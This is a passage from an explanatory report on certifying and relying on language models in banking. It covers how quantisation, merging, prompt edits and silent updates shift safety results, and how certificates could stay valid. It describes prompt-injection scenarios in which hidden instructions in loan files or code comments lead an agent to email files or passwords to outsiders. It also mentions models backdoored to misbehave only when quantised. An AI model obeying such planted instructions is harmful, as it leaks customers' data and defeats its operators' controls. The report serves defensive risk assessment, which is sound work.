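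Most of the nine cases involved AWQ or GPTQ, two popular ways of reducing weights to four bits. Formats with four to eight bits in GGUF, another common family, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantisation can also make a model refuse more requests. A four-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so the change was not clearly an improvement. By contrast, when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, a four-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

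To find out why, Kaya altered the original weights at random by as much as quantisation had. On average, these changes had almost no effect on refusals, but reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the direction of the effect. The result therefore depends on the exact errors in a particular copy, which differ between quantisation methods. Kadadekar found that the AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B refused direct harmful requests over 20 points less often. Kaya's copy, which was made with a different program and tested on jailbreaks, complied less often. A certificate for "the four-bit version" would be too vague to be useful, because there are many four-bit versions.

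The bank should compare rates over many prompts, not single answers. The AI judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for eight-bit copies, whose overall rates barely moved. Kaya's models had only three or four billion weights and Kadadekar's largest had about seven billion, so larger Granite models may react differently. Kaya also cites experiments in which attackers built models that behaved well at full precision and badly once quantised. A certifier that tested only the full-precision model would miss the bad behaviour.

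### Merging, new instructions and new tools

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, to get a model with the skills of each. The merged model can differ from all of the originals. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with the unrefined models they were made from. The merged models' safety scores fell towards those of the unrefined models on a test of toxic language, but hardly changed on a test of hazardous knowledge. Merging might therefore invalidate some of a model's certified claims but not others.

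Some methods for merging models are meant to preserve or improve safety. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly checked these methods with fixed tests on a few models or skills, rather than with attackers who adapt to the merged model. Certificates for both original models would not replace such testing, because nobody attacked the merged model.

A new system prompt doesn't change the weights but can change the results considerably, as it did in the hijacking tests on Kimi K2.5. Staff at the bank might rewrite the prompt to make letters friendlier and accidentally delete the sentence that tells the assistant to ignore instructions in loan files. If the bank changes the model and the prompt together, it can't tell which caused a new fault. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of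 change and recommends testing each part separately first.

Adding a tool can increase the harm from an attack without making the attack more likely to succeed. An attacker who hijacks a bank's assistant can make it send a customer's file to a stranger if it has an email tool, but not if it can only draft letters. A hijacking test run before the bank added the tool can't have measured this harm, because the assistant had no way to send anything.

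### Updates the customer doesn't control

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that organisations run their own tests on each update and automatically block any that fails. The bank can do this before it replaces its downloaded copy of Granite, but a supplier may update a hosted model without asking.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) studied how long the results of a fairness audit last. Models from several providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four hosted models. A year later, three of them were no longer available in the same way. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still had the same dated name, but its pattern of bias was significantly different. For example, its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

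Facchini can't tell what the provider changed, but the preference for elite universities appeared in every model at every date. A general finding like this can therefore stay true after a precise one no longer is, but a certificate that gives a number depends on the precise finding. In their documents, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, so a customer with a one-year certificate could lose the model halfway through.

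Customers can't rely on published safety reports to tell whether a model has changed. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers, seven of which publish numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the report. One model name, "deepseek-chat", referred to ten successive releases over nineteen months. Six of the nine providers also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which may discourage customers from running their own checks.

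These gaps are technically avoidable. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version of a model by a hash and keeps old versions available. Some other services supply the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which customers can monitor for changes. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), this can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. It does not show whether the change matters.

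### What information a derivative inherits

The bank might also download a version of Granite that a stranger has fine-tuned for financial letters. IBM's tests didn't cover that version. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that a model that passed an evaluation can have many derivatives that would fail it, and that nothing ensures that anyone evaluates them before use. Each time somebody modifies a model and uploads it again, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible for what.

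*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters of the models had some safety-related content. The three-quarters figure probably overstates how much buyers can learn, because the researchers searched for keywords, including common words such as "capabilities" and "integrity".

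Many model cards include a warning that the model may produce harmful content but don't describe how it was tested or what went wrong. Cards also rarely document whether another model influenced this one, for example by writing its training examples or grading its answers. A developer who builds on the model then can't tell where its refusals came from or what faults it may have inherited.

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. It would cover:

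- the exact version, its intended uses and the tools it can use;
- its heritage, meaning the models it came from, any merging, and any other models that shaped its training data;
- how the developer trained it to behave safely, and whether people or AI systems gave the feedback;
- how it behaved in tests with harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the test methods;
- known failures and anything the developer did not test.

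The card would also carry a notice that its safety findings apply only to this release. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations, and could refer to the original card but not copy it. For a fine-tuned Granite, the new developer would name IBM's version as the parent, describe the added data and report new results. A bank that saw IBM's old results on the fine-tuned model's page would know that the developer had not followed the template.

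Chae and colleagues accept that developers would still be reporting on themselves, so they suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites. Because Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to pass on a safety card, they also propose a revised licence with a model card and binding rules on use. But a model with such restrictions would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. A hosting site could achieve much of the same result by asking for the card at upload, without changing the licence.

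The template also fits chatbots better than the bank's assistant. It has boxes for cases where users tell the model to ignore its instructions, but none for instructions hidden in a file the model reads.

### Three rules for keeping a certificate valid

#### Bind it to an exact version

Under the simplest rule, a certificate covers only one version of a model, identified by its hash. Anyone can then check whether a file is covered without having to argue about whether a change was important. A certificate for a whole assistant would also have to record the prompt, the tools and the filters.

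The drawback is that a certificate doesn't cover repaired versions either. If IBM fixes a weakness that lets attackers hijack Granite, the repaired version is uncertified, so a bank whose rules require certified software might keep running the vulnerable version, which still has its certificate. Limiting a certificate to one version works best when new assessments are quick and cheap.

#### Approve a range of changes in advance

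The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced a similar problem with devices that contain AI. Their makers want to improve them regularly, but a significant change normally needs a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a maker can include planned changes in the original application. The plan has three parts:

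1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, including the performance that the changed device must reach.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a company makes software that finds fractures in X-rays and plans to retrain it on images from a new scanner. If the approved plan lists this change, and the company followed the protocol and the retrained software reached the required performance, the company documents the change and goes ahead. Otherwise it may have to apply again. The FDA stresses that a plan is optional and applies to the version of the device that the agency authorised it with, so a significant change outside the plan requires a new application.

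A certifier of language models could do the same for routine changes, for example by letting the bank fine-tune on new letters each quarter if every resulting model passed agreed tests for refusals and hijacking. Testing every model is essential because identical training runs can produce very different results. The company with the X-ray software can count missed fractures in images that doctors have labelled, but the bank faces attackers who change their methods. The plan would therefore have to cover updates to the test attacks as well as to the model, or a version could pass simply because the test was old.

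#### Retest, and let findings lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which a finding stays valid only while its stated assumptions hold about, for example, the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. If one of these changes materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody has reviewed the change. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review major events such as a new release when they happen, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily.

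This approach covers unplanned changes, which the FDA's does not. It also improves on testing only at fixed intervals. AIUC-1's quarterly tests, for example, could leave a change untested for almost three months if nothing else prompted a check. The remaining difficulty is deciding which changes are material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet, and warn auditors against overreacting to small changes.

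Abraham and Bucknall suggest that a large change in abilities or refusals should trigger a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in ordinary behaviour should trigger new documentation, and a change to a component, such as the system prompt or a tool, should trigger disclosure. Disclosure seems too weak for a certificate that covers an assistant. Telling customers that the assistant can now send email doesn't show what happens when someone hijacks it. Abraham and Bucknall also recognise that suppliers may learn to keep their scores steady on the monitored prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere.

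A certificate can identify the tested version by hash, list the routine changes that need only an agreed test, and lapse after any other change until someone reassesses the affected claims. This would cost more than a single audit, so it is easier to justify for an assistant that acts on its own than for one whose drafts a person always reads.

### Why a certifier can't recall downloaded copies

If researchers discover a serious backdoor in a certified model, the certifier can withdraw the certificate and correct its public register. If the model is hosted, the provider can then take the affected version offline for everyone. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives high priority to having mechanisms for replacing or deactivating a system that doesn't perform as intended, and people responsible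 for those mechanisms.

Only the people who run each copy of an open-weight model can take it out of use. The file keeps working without contact with the developer or certifier, and the Apache licence is irrevocable, so a user who keeps to its terms may lawfully continue to run the model. The developer probably doesn't know who has copies, and searching for the original hash won't find quantised or fine-tuned ones. Runtime attestation can show which version a machine is running, but somebody responsible for that machine has to check it and act.

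The bank therefore needs its own recall procedure. It should keep a list of every model it runs and the original version each came from, and assign someone to follow notices from the developer and the certifier. If a notice says that the original has a backdoor, the bank should also stop using its fine-tuned version until tests or repairs justify restarting it. If a certificate is withdrawn, the bank needs to find out why, because the reason may be an unpaid fee or an overdue audit rather than a danger in the model.

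### A certified model after three changes

Suppose a certifier has tested a model and certified three claims about it. The figures here are invented. The first claim is that the developer had the right to use the training data. The second is that the model complied with no more than 2% of the harmful requests in a named test. The third is that instructions hidden in a bank's loan files hijacked the model in no more than 2% of attempts, when the model had a specified prompt and no tools for contacting anyone outside the bank.

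The bank fine-tunes the model on its letters. The claim about the developer's data remains true, but it doesn't cover the letters, which contain personal details that the model may now repeat. The bank reruns both tests and finds that the model complies with 20% of the harmful requests, while the hijacking rate is still 2%. It then quantises the fine-tuned model and tests again. Compliance is now 21%, and the hijacking rate is still 2%. Because the bank tested after each step, it knows that fine-tuning caused most of the damage to refusals and that a different number format wouldn't repair it.

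Next, the bank lets the assistant send email. Suppose attackers submit 50 files a year, each with an independent 2% chance of hijacking it. Previously a loan officer read every draft and caught nine out of ten bad ones, so the chance of at least one successful attack in a year was

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.10.

If the assistant sends its messages without review, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.02)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.64.

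The risk has risen from about 10% to 64%, although the weights and the measured hijacking rate have not changed. The true hijacking rate may be higher than the measured one, because the tests did not include the email tool.

If the certificate applied only to the original hash, it stopped covering the bank's model at the first fine-tuning. A plan that allowed fine-tuning and quantisation as long as the model still passed both tests would have rejected the new version because of its refusals. Under live certification, the hijacking claim would lapse when the bank added email, because the certifier had assumed the model had no outside tools. The bank could bring the risk back down without changing the model by having an officer approve every message.

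## What a useful certificate would state, and how to decide on reliance

None of the best-known schemes certifies that a foundation model is secure, but the bank can work out what such a certificate should contain and ask suppliers for each item separately. The model in the specimen below, Example-8B, and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Specimen entry | Can a certifier fill it in today? |
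|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Example-8B 2.1 with eight-bit weights; hash of the signed manifest; serving software and settings | Yes |
| Intended use | Reading loan files in English and drafting letters, with the attached system prompt and no tool for sending anything | Yes |
| Attacks considered | Instructions hidden in loan files by an attacker who has a private copy of the model; not jailbreaks, backdoors or images | Yes, for kinds of attack that somebody has already thought of |
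| Properties and thresholds | Attacks from a varied set succeed at most 2% of the time, and the best attack from an automated search at most 20%; the model completes at least 95% of ordinary tasks | The certifier can measure these, but there are no accepted thresholds |
| Tests and sample sizes | 600 different attacks, tried once each: 5 succeeded. Best of 500 attacks from the search, tried on 200 new files: 28 successes. 400 ordinary tasks: 392 completed | Yes |
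| Assessor's access and independence | Access to the weights, prompt and developer's test records, but not the training data; an industry fund chose and paid the assessor | Access, yes; independent payment is rare |
| Assurance level | Limited: outside tests of one version, with the developer's account of its training taken on trust | Only in words, for lack of a common scale |
| Permitted changes | Fine-tuning on the user's own letters, if the new version passes the same tests | Partly |
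| Expiry | Six months after issue, or at once after any other change | Yes, but the period is a guess |
| Who may rely on it | Organisations that build the intended use on this version and test the finished system | Yes, but this alone gives them no right to compensation |

### Filling in the fields

Assessors can already describe the tested version well. For its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the eight-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that neither the number format nor the settings had made the model worse. A hash of the files would have completed the description. For agents, Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, because a scope that lists only "the agent" probably leaves out the product they will use. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI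 Agents* (2026) proposes a signature that ties each certificate to the agent's code, the model version and the formal description of the business on which the tests are based. Changing any of these would invalidate the certificate.

A test score also needs a margin of error. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) compares a good certificate to the calibration certificate for a measuring instrument, which gives the method, the measured value, the uncertainty and how long the result is valid. In the specimen certificate, five of 600 attacks succeed, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate for attacks of this kind is below about 1.7% at 95% confidence, so the model passes. If one of 100 attacks succeeded, the measured rate would be similar, at 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 4.7%, and the certifier should refuse the certificate.

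The specimen has separate limits for the varied set and the best attack because a bank that saw only the 0.8% success rate would be unprepared for an attacker who found the text that works 14% of the time. The certificate should also define a successful attack. CAISI's hijacking test records whether the agent completed the malicious task fully or only partly, and a certifier who ignored partial successes would report a lower success rate.

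The thresholds are the hardest part because nobody has agreed what rate is acceptable, and the 2% and 20% here are arbitrary. There is more agreement on how to combine results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum levels called floors, and an agent that fails a safety floor is not approved, however well it does its ordinary work. Under *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a system's overall rating is the lowest it gets for any stage of its development and use. A threshold can be too high. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* requires a completeness score of 0.95 for every applicable set of regulations, which no agent in its pilot study reached.

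*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* also has a good way to discourage developers from withholding information. Its lowest rating is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is worse than the rating for failing to meet basic industry expectations, so a developer can't improve its rating by hiding records that would show a failure.

A certificate should describe its assurance level in words because the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are for audits of whole frontier companies. They warn that conclusions from their shortest audits have "a short half-life", which supports an early expiry date for a certificate based on a few weeks of tests. But there isn't enough evidence to show whether six months is too long, or which model changes are harmless enough to permit without a new test.

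### What it means to rely on a claim

An organisation relies on a claim when it acts on it without checking it. The bank relies on IBM's test results if it gives its assistant an email account because those results were good, but not if it first repeats the tests on the assistant itself. Every organisation relies on some claims because it can't check everything. A bank doesn't examine the circuits in its processors, for example.

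Whether reliance is reasonable depends on the use. Let *q* be the chance that the claim is false for the bank's purpose, *L* the loss if the bank acts on it and it is false, and *C* the cost of a check that would reveal this. Relying on the claim is cheaper than checking it if

*q* × *L* < *C*.

A bank could rely on a certificate for one use of an AI assistant but not for another. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the certificate's claim about hijacking is false, and a proper test costs $20,000. If the assistant summarises public brochures and a hijacking would cost $10,000, the expected loss is $500 and the bank can reasonably skip the test. If the assistant handles customers' files and a hijacking would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $250,000 and the bank should test.

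A better certificate lowers *q*. Some checks, such as verifying a signature, take so little effort that there is no reason to skip them. Other claims, such as the absence of a backdoor, can't be adequately checked however much the bank spends. If the possible loss from relying on such a claim is large, the bank has to change how it uses the model so that less can go wrong.

To make this calculation, the bank has to describe the use precisely. Hsu, a former acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, and colleagues suggest describing an agent by how much it does on its own, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For example, a loan agent might check an applicant's credit and fill in the application, but pause for approval before writing to the bank's systems. A fraud detector might decline card payments within milliseconds, but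 only under preset rules.

US regulators' guidance on managing model risk doesn't tell banks how to decide whether to rely on a certified foundation model. Hsu and colleagues point out that the version issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI and AI agents.

### A Granite model that reads documents offline

Suppose a bank uses a Granite model to copy incomes, employers and dates from pay slips into a table. The model runs on a server with no network connection and has no tools. Even if somebody hijacks it, it can't send a customer's file to anyone, so the bank can prevent leaks without relying on a claim about hijacking.

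Running the model offline doesn't prevent every attack. An applicant could hide an instruction in a pay slip for the model to report a higher income, and a loan officer might approve a loan based on that figure. The bank can catch this by comparing the reported income with the payments on the applicant's bank statements. It can also cheaply check the model's accuracy on ordinary pay slips by having staff copy a few hundred by hand and comparing their figures with the model's.

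Many pay slips arrive as scans, so the bank would probably choose Granite Vision, which IBM offers for documents and charts, or granite-docling, a small document model on IBM's list of hosted models. IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may not cover either model, but this matters little here. IBM has signed newly released vision models since April 2026, so the bank can check where the file came from. It can test the rest itself, except for claims such as where the training data came from, for which it still has to rely on IBM.

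### GLM-5.2 as a coding agent with network access

A coding agent reads code, installs libraries and runs commands. An attacker could plant a comment in a public library that tells the agent to copy the bank's passwords to an outside address. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's simulated office, but this doesn't show that it also resists instructions in code comments or error messages. If the bank relied on that result for a coding agent, it would be applying it to a use that CAISI didn't test.

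The possible loss is also large, because GLM-5.2 is good at hacking. A hijacked agent inside the bank's network could steal passwords and look for weaknesses in other systems. The bank should therefore test the agent with attacks planted in code, let it connect only to approved addresses, keep live passwords out of its reach and have engineers review its changes before they take effect.

According to Hsu and colleagues, the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 agent-written code changes each week after human review. Reviewers with that much to read may start approving changes out of habit. If the approval records show "reflexive acceptance", Hsu and colleagues would treat the claim of human supervision as false. A bank can measure the problem by slipping harmless imitation attacks into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

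The same agent could do much less damage in a disposable test environment with no passwords and no route to the bank's other systems. CAISI's result might be enough for engineers to start experimenting there.

### A hosted closed model

A bank that uses a hosted model has to rely on the provider for more, because it can't inspect the files or confirm which version is running. It also relies on the provider's promises about data. Morgan describes services that charge less in return for the right to train on customers' data, others that promise to store nothing, and many that don't train on the data but may keep it for some days. He sensibly advises getting these promises in writing, but the bank still can't check whether the provider keeps them.

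An organisation can also lose access to a hosted model for reasons it didn't cause and can't control. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July.

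Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so customers could switch. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider, before switching, whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules require a further review of the replacement. It also recommends looking for software that calls a suspended model indirectly. A bank that had tested only Fable 5 would have had to choose between stopping work and using a model it hadn't tested.

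Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, which blocks the technique from the Amazon report over 99% of the time. Anthropic says the filter flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and that Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. A bank's test results from 10 June would therefore not fully describe the service the bank got in July under the same name.

The interruption could happen again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A security certificate doesn't cover this risk. The bank can reduce it by testing a second model in advance and practising the changeover. If the second model is downloaded, no provider can turn it off, but the bank has to maintain it and may have to accept weaker performance.

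### What hijackings could cost in a year

Suppose the bank's loan assistant can send email and receives 2,000 hostile messages a year, each with a 2% chance of hijacking it. A loan officer approves every action and stops 95% of the harmful ones. All these numbers are invented. The bank can expect

2,000 × 0.02 = 40 hijackings,

and

40 × (1 − 0.95) = 2 harmful actions that get through.

Two harmful actions a year is an average. If the messages are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)<sup>2,000</sup>, or about 86%.

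The result is proportional to the hijacking rate. At 0.1%, the bank could expect two hijackings a year and one harmful action every ten years. At 20%, the specimen certificate's limit for the best attack, it could expect 400 hijackings and 20 harmful actions a year. A bank that plans only for the 2% rate could therefore underestimate both by a factor of ten.

The assistant's permissions can matter even more. The next table shows the same two harmful actions a year, with only what a hijacked assistant can do changed. The costs are invented.

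| Worst action available | Cost each time | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Send a misleading letter to the applicant whose file it is reading | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Email that applicant's file to a stranger | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Search all the loan files and email them to a stranger | $5 million | $10 million |

If the bank starts in the last row, a much better model, with a hijacking rate of 0.1%, would lower the expected cost from $10 million to $500,000. Keeping its present model but letting it open only one file at a time would lower the cost to $100,000. The bank could also combine the better model with the one-file limit.

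If the assistant handles 100,000 messages a year and each approval takes a minute, approvals would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The officer may also catch fewer than 95% of harmful actions over time. Only 40 of the 100,000 messages would lead to a hijacking, so almost everything the officer reviews would be harmless, and they might stop reading carefully. If they caught only 80% of harmful actions, eight would get through instead of two. Attackers can also write messages that lead to ordinary-looking letters, and if one such letter gets past the officer, the next probably will too.

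The calculation also treats the number of hostile messages as fixed, although attackers who succeed are likely to send more. It leaves out backdoors and accidental errors, such as putting one customer's details into another's letter. Such errors may be more common than attacks. The calculation is mainly useful for deciding which number the bank should work on first.

### Who pays when a claim is false

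If one of the two harmful actions sends a borrower's file to a criminal, IBM owes the bank nothing under the Apache licence. The certifier owes the bank nothing either, unless it has agreed to compensate people who rely on the certificate.

Suppliers sometimes promise to cover certain losses, an arrangement called an indemnity. IBM indemnifies customers, without a cap, against intellectual-property claims over the models it develops. IBM's *Models*, a page about its document-extraction product, extends the protection to the output of covered models, but warns that the terms for some other companies' models require customers to give up such claims against the developer. IBM's indemnity could be valuable if an author sued the bank over text that Granite had produced. It doesn't cover a leaked loan file, because that isn't an intellectual-property claim. The indemnity is also part of a customer's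 contract with IBM, so a bank that only downloads Granite shouldn't assume that it applies.

The bank's existing insurance may not pay either. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, describes a standard clause that insurers have been able to add to US general liability policies since January 2026. This ISO is the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, not the standards body. The clause removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. By April, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the standard clauses or their own versions.

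In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force and finds no replacement coverage on the "admitted" market, where state regulators oversee insurers' policies.

A leaked file is more likely to lead to a claim under a bank's cyber or professional liability policy than under its general liability policy. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that the exclusions are spreading to professional liability policies too. A policy that doesn't mention AI isn't necessarily safer, because the omission could lead to disputes over claims, according to a warning reported by Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. The bank should ask its insurer in writing whether each policy covers an AI agent that obeys a stranger's instruction.

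Some insurers sell cover for AI agents. ElevenLabs announced the first policy for voice agents based on an AIUC-1 certificate, after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It says companies can now insure against events such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. Its announcement doesn't mention the policy's limit, price or exclusions, so a bank that uses such an agent should find out whether the policy would compensate the bank or only the supplier. Even a large payout wouldn't undo the disclosure of a borrower's file to a criminal.

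### Should anyone certify a model by itself?

Hsu and colleagues would assess each agent as an organisation has set it up, rather than the model or product it is based on, because an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live passwords. The table of costs supports this approach, since changing only the permissions raised the expected loss from $4,000 to $10 million. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* likewise makes each certificate valid for one agent only.

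However, as Soder and Oueslati argue, one shared assessment of a model can be cheaper than many separate ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared assessment costs $500,000 and cuts the cost of testing each bank's assistant from $150,000 to $100,000. With four banks, the shared assessment costs more than it saves. It breaks even at ten, and with fifty it saves $2 million overall.

The saving depends on how much of the evidence carries over to each system. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are "up to 75%" of the way to an AIUC-1 certificate, and that one customer got its certificate in four weeks. ElevenLabs is promoting its own platform, and the 75% figure could apply only to the simplest agents. Even if the figure is right, the remaining quarter may include the tools and permissions that determine how much harm an agent can do.

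Hsu and colleagues propose a way to reuse evidence across agents without certifying a model's behaviour in general. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on a shared platform, which is too many agents for an assessor to examine each from scratch. Under the proposal, an assessor would test the limits the platform enforces on every agent, such as which actions are unavailable and which data it can't reach. Each agent would inherit those limits but still need its own profile for everything else. Such limits carry over from one agent to another much better than a hijacking rate does. If the platform's software has no way to send email outside the bank, no agent on it can do so, whereas a new prompt can change how often attackers hijack a model.

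If one agent breaks a limit, every profile that depends on the platform becomes void. This makes sense because the same fault could affect all the agents, but it would also give BNY's managers a strong reason to argue that an incident didn't count as a breach. An outside assessor should therefore decide whether an agent broke a limit.

Model certificates are similarly useful as evidence for whoever assesses the complete system. The last field of the specimen therefore limits reliance to organisations that also test the complete system.

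Hsu and colleagues would let the bank do most of this in stages. It would first describe the agent and its limits from existing records, then test the agent in its own environment. If the possible harm justifies the cost, it would also bring in an independent assessor to run the same tests. If that costs too much, the bank can take away some of the agent's permissions instead.
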